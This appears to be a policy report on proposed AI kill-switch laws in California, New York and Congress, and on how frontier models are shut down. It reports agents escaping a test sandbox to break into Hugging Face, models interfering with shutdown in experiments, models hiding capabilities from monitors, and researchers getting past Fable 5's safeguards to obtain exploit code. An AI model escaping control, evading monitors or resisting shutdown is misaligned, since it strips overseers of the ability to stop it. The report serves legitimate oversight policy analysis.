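The trigger would be broader than anything in New York's law, because a serious risk of losing control would be enough, even without death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in could plausibly have met it. It is less certain that officials would have heard in time, because the attack lasted only several days. The report's proposed deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would help, since it is 48 hours instead of the current 15 days and a day shorter than New York's, but 48 hours is still a long time during such an attack.

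Several other recommendations affect whether the state could trust a company's shutdown tests. The state would license verification organizations and could revoke the license of one that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. An evaluator that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient about a faulty shutdown switch. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues.

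The report also proposes that California cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A cap could slow or prevent the creation of a dangerous model, whereas a shutdown order would deal with one that already exists.

The report deals only with catastrophic risk, according to Jefferson Public Radio, and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children. The governor's office announced baseline standards for "all AI developers", but UA.News describes them as standards for major developers of advanced models, which seems more likely given the report's focus.

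### From recommendations to legislation

California still cannot order a shutdown under the proposed framework, because the recommendations need a new law. Xavier Becerra, the Democrat elected in November to succeed Newsom, quickly backed them. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that he promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. According to Jefferson Public Radio, he aims to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

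Newsom wanted to move sooner. On Monday, November 23, he said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office, according to Saxena. Legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on December 7, which left about two weeks of the 30 days. In September, Newsom had suggested a special session, but he does not appear to have called one by early December.

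Becerra's pledge means the proposal would probably survive a missed deadline. How lawmakers would change the text is less certain. SB 1047 lost its limited duty exemption before it passed, and New York's RAISE bill lost its bar on release after passage. The power to order an immediate shutdown, with court review only afterwards, is an obvious target for companies that want a narrower law.

### Newsom's order and Hochul's statement

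Hochul raised the idea of a kill switch on Monday, September 21, three days after Newsom signed his order. The accounts of her news conference do not mention her or her office linking the idea to California.

There is good reason to suspect that Newsom's order had some influence on Hochul's proposal. New York had modeled the final RAISE Act on SB 53, and Politico's interview with Newsom described that law as the start of "copycat lawmaking" in states such as New York and Illinois. Hochul's office had followed California's AI legislation closely, so it almost certainly noticed an order that made national news.

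However, both governors were reacting to the same events. Hochul had called for government action on September 9, more than a week before Newsom's order, after the same resignation that alarmed California lawmakers. She might have thought of a kill switch without him. Most likely, the summer's incidents made her want to strengthen the law and she got the idea for this particular addition from Newsom's order, but that is an inference from the dates.

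The two governors' actions differ more clearly, because Newsom took several steps that Hochul did not. He asked named agencies a specific question, required an answer by a fixed date and asked for it as proposed changes to state law. He also specified that any switch should have continuing independent verification, and he named outside advisers within five days.

The governors were closer on substance. As of September 21, neither had said what event would trigger a shutdown or whether the state could order one. Newsom's process produced proposed answers to both in eight weeks.

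New York could use those answers without repeating the study, much as it used SB 53. It also has an interest in what California decides, because many of the companies New York regulates are based there. If California ordered one of them to shut a model down completely, people in New York would lose access too, and their state would have no formal say in the decision.

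## Shutdown bills in Congress

When Hochul proposed studying an AI kill switch on September 21, the House of Representatives already had a bill that would let the federal government order an AI shutdown. Five days earlier, a senator had tried and failed to pass a bill requiring companies to build their own kill switches. Neither bill had become law by early December. Other federal proposals, including a draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October, would do more to limit what New York can require.

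### The House bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down".

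The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, measured at cloud prices, the same cost threshold as SB 1047. Its duties apply to a company that runs such a system, or a product built on one, and offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have had at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. The RAISE Act counts revenue from any source, so it could cover a large company whose AI earns little.

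The revenue test, read literally, could miss a newly released model because it has no sales from the year before. The secretary of homeland security could close that gap when updating the definitions by rule, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. A company that publishes a model's weights but hosts nothing would also fall outside the bill.

The secretary would have the same 90 days to issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to:

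- stop inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce answers or actions
- cut off users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the system down

The bill does not define "shut down" or mention training, which SB 1047 included in its definition of a full shutdown. Throttling is also less certain than the press release suggests, because the secretary must consider requiring a graduated set of measures but does not have to require them. These measures include slowing a system, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The last of these is a more practical way to deal with disruption than anything in SB 1047.

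In an op-ed, Lieu called the response "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when nothing less would work. The bill's text is looser because it requires an order to be proportionate to the incident but does not require the secretary to try a milder measure first.

### Who could order a shutdown, and on what showing

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need a judge's approval. The bill sets no standard of evidence. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and that the department would get no direct access to the company's servers.

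Any of four events would count as a covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

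Only unintended conduct has to cause harm, and the harm required is far below the RAISE Act's threshold for catastrophic risk. The loss-of-control category is very broad. Its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission, but much lesser misbehavior by an AI agent could arguably fit. In practice, the main limit on the secretary would be that orders must be proportionate.

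However, the incident must already have happened, and companies would have 15 days to report it. An attack as short as the one on Hugging Face could therefore be over before officials heard of it. New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter deadline but covers fewer kinds of incident.

It is also doubtful that the House bill would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during a test. Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill attaches no such condition to "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably have argued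 that the incident was not covered.

The timing may explain this mismatch. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters probably did not have an escaped test in mind. The date also weakens one criticism in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

### Appeals, penalties and checks on the switch

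After receiving an order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Federal officials would verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review. The bill does not require companies to test their switches before an emergency, whereas Newsom's order envisions continual independent testing. The secretary would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down.

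A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Court review would come only after the order, as in California's November recommendations.

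Fines could reach $2 million a day for violations, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher maximum, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. The secretary could impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, which would be too slow to stop a system during an attack. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to go to court.

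Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The 15-day reporting deadline supports this. Thierer also predicted that companies would settle for meeting the government's minimum standard instead of competing on safety. That is more speculative, but requiring companies to have a switch without requiring them to test it leaves room for minimal compliance.

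### Senator Kennedy's attempt

On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. Unanimous consent avoids the usual committee work and debate, but it fails if a single senator objects.

Kennedy told the Senate that any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States would need a kill switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). As under SB 1047, the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy describes a kill switch as "basically an emergency shut-off" in The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

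Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis".

The strength of this objection depends on how the bill defined an advanced model, which news accounts of the exchange do not explain. The thresholds in the House bill would largely answer it, because few makers of medical software earn $500 million a year from a system that took $100 million of computing to develop. A doctor's software might still stop working if it ran on a large company's model and that company shut the model down.

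Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could cause further delay. He conceded that his bill was imperfect, but argued that lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", The New York Sun reported.

The day before, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators of both parties had told the Associated Press that no AI bill would move soon. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acted "until we have a holy heck moment".

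Paul's objection blocked only the fast route. The Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The day after the objection, Lower (2026) reported in *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* that Republican leaders were calling AI fearmongering a political hoax and urging calm.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to congressional offices. It would let the government block a model's release or use, but only with a court order. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describe the steps:

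1. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess a company and its frontier models. The company may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" reports it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. If the department agrees that the risk exists, it may ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
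4. The judge decides. No other federal department, agency or officer may suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These thresholds match the RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk, but New York uses them mainly to decide what companies must assess and report. Anthropic's draft would use them to decide whether the government could stop a model, and the word "imminent" makes the test stricter. The Hugging Face break-in involved models evading controls, but it would probably have failed the test because the published accounts don't point to imminent harm on that scale.

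The draft would not let the government block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects to this limit and notes that AI-powered fraud would not justify blocking a model either. The article somewhat overstates its case in saying that the government could not regulate a model below the threshold, because the draft would still require companies to test their models and publish safety information.

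Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more favorable. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker in some important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a summer House bill that would let the government halt deployment of dangerous models. One of the main differences was the emergency shutdown power. Bullock said someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit that power, since a president hostile to a particular AI company could easily abuse it. Anthropic had reason to worry about such abuse, because the federal government had forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models in June.

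Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was much harsher in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that Anthropic seemed more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. He especially objected that the draft would override important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement.

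Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a longer reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the aim was to let the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". That sounds like a lower bar than an imminent catastrophe, so either the draft set a higher bar than Anthropic intended or Cimino described it loosely.

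He wrote that Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws to make clear that states keep an important role in some areas, including "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model", the issue Hochul had raised. Mowshowitz thought the reply was an improvement but still unacceptable, because the draft fell short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had set as its condition for overriding state law. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft by early December.

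### Room for a New York rule

The Lieu–Moran bill would leave New York free to adopt its own shutdown requirement. It has no clause overriding state AI rules, and its only limit on state law is to exempt nonpublic information submitted by companies from open-records laws. A court could still strike down a New York rule if a company could not obey both it and a federal order. Kennedy's bill, as he described it, would also allow a state requirement, but his short speech is weak evidence of how the bill's text would affect state law.

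Anthropic's draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical incident reporting, which would remove much of the RAISE Act. The list does not include a requirement only to have a kill switch, and Cimino's promised revision would protect such a requirement more clearly. But a New York rule requiring an outside organization to test the switch might count as a third-party audit rule, and without its own incident reports, the state might not know when a shutdown was needed.

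The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, raises the same problem. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the same three areas. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, but she had not released the revised text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast.

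The broadest threat to a New York rule may come from the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. It would let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, let companies challenge the decision in federal court, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether a state shutdown rule would survive.

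President Trump opposes state AI laws, but after his December 2025 executive order, Lieu's office argued that "only Congress" could set a national framework that displaces them. Lieu accepts federal rules that override weaker state rules, but he told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that he would reject a bill that stopped states from having stricter ones.

In late November the Lieu–Moran bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, when unfinished bills expire. If it fails, he will be in a better position to try again in the new Congress. Democrats will control the House, and they have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post there.

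## New York's own bills and Hochul's next steps

New York legislators were already trying to strengthen the RAISE Act when Hochul proposed the kill switch study on September 21. They introduced a more ambitious bill in late October. None of their bills is known to require a kill switch. The October bill comes closest, because it would let the attorney general ask a judge to halt dangerous AI work and would let DIGIT limit a company's computing power.

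| Bill | Sponsors | Last reported status | Shutdown duty or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent review of large developers | Gounardes | In a Senate committee, September 21 | None reported |
| State minimum standards for safety frameworks | Gounardes | In a Senate committee, September 21 | None reported, but the standards could include one |
| TERMINATOR Act | Not named in Clark's summary | New bill, September 21 | Unknown |
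| RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731) | Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright | In the Senate Rules Committee, November 2 | Court orders to halt dangerous activity, and limits on computing |

### The bills reported in September

One of the two bills that World Journal describes would require an independent third party to audit each large frontier developer every year. The original RAISE bill included such audits, but lawmakers cut them.

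Gounardes's other bill could do more to establish a kill switch requirement. A company can now leave a shutdown procedure out of its safety framework. If the state set minimum standards for the frameworks, it could require each one to include such a procedure and specify how often the company must test it. New York would then have something close to the shutdown duty in California's SB 1047 without a separate kill switch law. World Journal does not report that Gounardes intended this.

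Bores, the act's Assembly sponsor, wanted the state to get more data from companies and look further into expanding monitoring and safety testing requirements. These measures would help officials notice a dangerous model but not stop it.

The TERMINATOR Act is much harder to assess. Clark wrote only that it would build on the RAISE Act "in several significant ways". Its name, which suggests a bill about machines that resist being switched off, is weak evidence of what the text requires, because sponsors choose names like this to attract attention. The act could be one of Gounardes's two bills, since World Journal gives no names or numbers for them.

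### RAISE Act 2.0

Gounardes and Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October. Gounardes said that it was time to "rein in the AI arms race" and that the public could not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*).

The bill would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. This would include well-funded companies that have not yet released a product, many of which fall below the RAISE Act's revenue threshold.

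BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* and PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* fill in other details. Together with Fox-Sowell's article, they describe a bill under which companies would have to:

- let independent examiners, licensed by the state, evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments, with an outside audit every year
- assess their risks every 90 days
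- report every quarter on their computing resources and on how much of their AI research they have automated, including any use of models to speed up the development of later ones
- notify the state within 72 hours of a significant increase in risk or in research automation
- have a senior officer certify what they file

The fines would be much larger than they are now. The RAISE Act's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, which would become the maximum for each day the violation lasts. The maximum for a first violation would be $1 million a day. PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million.

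None of the three articles mentions a duty to build or test a kill switch, but the bill would give the state two ways to intervene. DIGIT could limit the computing resources a developer uses for training models and for automated AI research, when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could seek court orders to halt dangerous activities, including orders that restrict a model's deployment in New York.

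A strict enough limit on computing would stop a training run, and Fox-Sowell does not mention any need for DIGIT to ask a judge first. But the limits she describes do not cover the computing power a company uses to run finished models for customers, so DIGIT could slow the creation of a more dangerous model but probably could not take an existing one offline. DIGIT would also depend on companies to obey, since they can train models in data centers far from New York. The quarterly reports on computing resources would give officials some way to check.

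The attorney general's power partly restores the injunctions that Hochul's chapter amendment removed. It may go further, because the June 2025 bill banned only the deployment of dangerous models, while "dangerous activities" could include a company's work inside its own laboratory. Like the June bill, and unlike California's November recommendations, the power would require a judge to rule before a shutdown.

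DIGIT might have had no power to intervene in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test at the time, which is neither training nor, on an ordinary reading, automated AI research. A court order could have applied, but the attorney general would have had to learn of the attack, prepare a case and find a judge while it was still going on.

RAISE Act 2.0 would be better at informing the state than at stopping an attack. If the bill's text is as broad as press accounts suggest, a "significant increase" in risk would meet its standard even if no one were hurt, whereas the current rule on loss of control requires someone to be hurt. Agents that broke out of a test and into another company's systems would very plausibly meet the new standard.

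Ben Snyder, director of state policy at Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks the independent examiners are among the most important parts of the bill. He told Fox-Sowell that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited access to information. The investigators themselves also reported having limited data. Snyder said the computing limits are a response to companies developing AI faster than safety measures can keep up, especially as AI does more of the research.

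BKReader reports that the bill is in the Senate Rules Committee, where New York bills introduced late in the year normally go. It mentions no vote, so its summary line overstates the bill's progress by saying senators are "advancing" it. New York bills that have not passed expire at the end of each two-year legislative term. The current term ends with 2026, so supporters will have to reintroduce RAISE Act 2.0 in January under a new number, along with any of the September bills they still want. They would lose little, since the legislature is not known to have voted on any of these bills, and they could borrow from California's recommendations in the new versions.

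### Shutdown as a penalty in the chatbot law

On October 28, while these bills were pending, Hochul signed a law that can lead to the shutdown of an AI product. Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Bores sponsored the law, which protects children from chatbots and does not address frontier models escaping control.

The law bans "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) says the law applies to most chatbots that hold a continuing conversation, whether or not a company markets them as companions. For example, a chatbot may not present itself to a child as human, flatter the child, encourage secrecy or promote self-harm. It also may not use anything the child said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier.

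The attorney general could sue a company that breaks these rules. The penalties could include monetary damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, according to the Associated Press story in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. WPDH's *NY First in the Nation with AI Law for Kids* gives a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 per violation. Legal 500 and the Associated Press both say the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so The Paypers' date of June 1 is probably a mistake.

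This is very different from an emergency switch. The state would have to show that a company had already broken the law, and a lawsuit can take months. The Associated Press does not say how much a shutdown would cover, but a law about minors in New York seems unlikely to justify closing a chatbot to adults in other states. Even shutting down a chatbot completely could leave the underlying model running in the company's other products or its laboratory. The law also excludes some internal business uses, and it would not have applied to the agents in the Hugging Face break-in because they were not talking to children.

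The chatbot law shows that Hochul will accept a shutdown as a penalty for an AI company. From January, the attorney general will in principle be able to seek the shutdown of a chatbot that manipulates a child, but the RAISE Act will contain no similar remedy for a model that escapes its developer's control. The difference is partly political. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot supported the chatbot law, and a judge applying it would be responding to harm that people can already see.

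Vague wording could make judges reluctant to use the penalty. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. She asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A law on loss of control would raise much the same question about when an AI agent's ordinary mistakes become dangerous enough to justify a shutdown.

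On November 24, Hochul signed another law that can be used to stop AI products. ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years* reports that the ban covers toys with built-in AI companions for children 12 and younger, and starts on February 22, 2027. The attorney general can ask a court to stop violations and impose penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each one. The order would stop a company from making or selling the toy in New York, but would not require anyone to shut down the model behind it.

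### The research center and the registration portal

On November 10, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). She had first announced it in January with a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The state and SUNY are adding $25 million, according to a Politico report quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026).

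More than 80 researchers from across the state will contribute to the center's work, which includes testing advanced AI systems for safety and security. They will use the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private funders. Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University, and Greg Morrisett, vice provost of Cornell Tech, will lead the work.

Both leaders described problems like those in the Hugging Face break-in. Wing said that "swarms of autonomous agents" require new techniques to detect when they are about to do harm and to prevent it. Morrisett told CBS News that the center could work on using formal methods, which are mathematical ways of proving that software behaves as intended, to keep agents from escaping their sandboxes (the closed environments where companies test them). This research could reduce the need for shutdowns, and better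 detection would make a kill switch more useful.

The center's main weakness is its limited access. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act will not solve this for unreleased models, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face break-in. The center therefore could not check whether a company can stop a model running inside its laboratory unless the company gave it access. The examiners in RAISE Act 2.0 would be better placed to check this, if the state gave them enough access to test companies' claims.

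The center can at least evaluate companies' written shutdown plans. The Paypers reports that the center will help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. If a framework had a weak shutdown procedure or none, the center's researchers could ask for more detail, but they could not require the company to change the framework, because the RAISE Act gives no one that power.

The state announced its registration portal at about the same time. Companies that fail to register risk enforcement action, though a spokesperson declined to say how enforcement would work. Registration would be useful for a kill switch rule because it gives DIGIT contact details for each large developer, which an official with the power to order a shutdown would need. But registering does not commit a company to answering an emergency call or obeying a shutdown order.

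### The veto

Hochul also vetoed a bill in November that would have required every generative AI platform to warn users that its output might be inaccurate. Gonzalez and Assemblymember Clyde Vanel had introduced it after Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* reports that technology trade groups lobbied against the bill.

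In her veto statement, Hochul objected to the bill's "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach," which she said ignored context. She said the bill would have applied even to artistic content not meant to be factual and might violate federal free speech protections.

Her reasons for the veto would be weak objections to a kill switch limited to frontier models, because such a rule would apply to a handful of companies and would not force them to display a message chosen by the state. Her first objection, which resembles the one Senator Paul raised in Washington, would be stronger against a rule covering all generative AI. But the veto shows that near-unanimous support in the legislature is not enough to win Hochul's signature, even for a modest duty that ChatGPT already meets. Vanel hopes to agree on a compromise with her office next year.

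### Plans for January, and the missing study

On November 24, the day she signed the toy ban, Hochul said she was planning a package of AI proposals for her State of the State address in January. Clark (2026) reported the plan in *Hochul eyes AI in her 2027 policy agenda* but did not name a kill switch among the proposals. New York governors use the address to set out their agenda for the year, so it would be the obvious place to propose a kill switch.

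Hochul's record on AI gives mixed evidence about what she will do. In May she ruled out a full moratorium on new data centers, but within a couple of months she imposed one by executive order, according to the WNYC reporter Jon Campbell in WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). A tentative remark from her can therefore become policy quickly. Campbell described her as a former champion of AI who grew more skeptical as public opinion shifted, and who promoted the moratorium aggressively in her reelection campaign. She made the kill switch remark during the same campaign, about six weeks before the election. The softening of the RAISE Act in 2025 and the November veto suggest that she is more cautious when considering a specific bill.

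Lawmakers also passed a stricter data center moratorium than Hochul's earlier in the year, and she has until the end of December to sign or veto it. Her decision will show better than her speeches how far she is willing to go against the technology companies.

Hochul's last State of the State address, on January 13, 2026, included a plan for an office called DIGIT. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no details of the office's structure or authority. The amendment that set out the office's powers became law in March, but Hochul and lawmakers had negotiated much of it in December. The research center launched ten months after it was announced. A kill switch proposal in January 2027 could have just as little detail, and it would start without an agreed bill.

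The study that Hochul suggested in September does not seem to have begun either. Reports on the chatbot law, the research center, the veto and the toy ban do not mention a kill switch, and no agency appears to have announced that it is examining one. The research center could now plausibly handle the technical part of such a study, since its leaders already want to work on runaway agents, and DIGIT could examine the legal part. As of early December, Hochul is not known to have asked either of them to do so or set a date for a report.

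## How an AI system is shut down, and two shutdowns of 2026

Any study of a kill switch for New York would first have to define what the switch would turn off. A company runs many copies of a frontier model, on different computers and for different purposes, and it can stop some of them while the rest keep running. In June 2026 the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two models from its customers. In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models but did not withdraw the products it already sold.

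### What there is to switch off

The simplest step in a shutdown is to cut off customers' access. People reach most frontier models over the internet, through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer can refuse requests from one account or from everyone. If Amazon, Google or Microsoft resells the model through its own cloud service, the developer may need that company to act as well.

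Cutting access also stalls customers' AI agents. In an agent, a program sends the model a description of the situation, the model returns the next action, and the program carries it out and sends back the result. Without the model's output, this loop stops. But ordinary software that the agent has already installed can keep running. The developer also still has the model, so its employees can keep using it and its researchers can keep training the next version.

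Agents often hold credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let them into email accounts, code stores and other systems. The owner of each system can cancel the credentials for it, but an agent that loses one credential can try others, including stolen ones. During the July break-in, Hugging Face could remove OpenAI's agents from its own servers but could not control the models, which were running at OpenAI. OpenAI has since reduced "standing privileges" in its research systems, meaning permissions that stay valid when nobody needs them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

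Normally, only the developer can stop a training or evaluation job. These jobs can be dangerous because of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks, often with tools and code, and software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model is therefore acting long before its release. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so stopping a job delays their work but does not destroy the model. Other jobs using the same model continue unless the developer stops those too.

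The bluntest option is to turn off the computers. The data center's operator, either the developer or a cloud company, can cut the power or the network connection. This works even if the model has tampered with the software that controls it, which matters because models have interfered with shutdown in some experiments. But it also stops everything else on those machines, possibly including unrelated customers' work. The model's weights remain in storage, and copies in other data centers keep running.

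Even SB 1047's full shutdown would not have canceled the credentials that agents hold on other people's systems.

### Published and stolen weights

None of these controls helps much once other people have downloaded the model's weights. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 generally scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

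Someone who runs a downloaded copy does not need an account with Moonshot or a connection to its servers, so Moonshot cannot cut off their access. Websites that offer the file could remove it, but that would only prevent new downloads. Another article in Just Security likewise points out that a government ban cannot recall weights people have already downloaded.

Kimi K3's size does give officials some leverage. Even compressed to half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people will therefore use the model through a hosting company, which a government can find. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

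It is uncertain whether American officials could lawfully use hosting as a chokepoint. The blog Interconnected notes that hosting companies used to download open models and sell access to them without a deal with the Chinese developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, doubts that courts would clearly allow a ban on that kind of use, because a download might count as exempt "information". If a host needs a contract with Moonshot, the government could try to restrict that transaction. Either way, a company or criminal group with enough computers of its own could keep running a downloaded model.

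Stolen weights are even harder to stop, because the thief has a strong reason to hide and no host advertises the model. The only reliable time to stop an open-weight model is before publication. Unlike a kill switch, a release rule like the one lawmakers removed from the RAISE Act could stop a model at that point.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's treatment of new frontier models a de facto licensing system. The system is voluntary on paper. An executive order in early June called for a framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models before release. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Companies had already seen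 the government act in June against a model it was worried about.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 had strong protections against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the administration on Thursday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

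The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Mondaq's *License To Model* puts the deadline at 90 minutes. Fortune (2026) was reporting the shutdown by 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived.

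The department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license to export a particular thing. This did not require a judge or a new regulation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the letter cited. One restricts exports for military intelligence purposes in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

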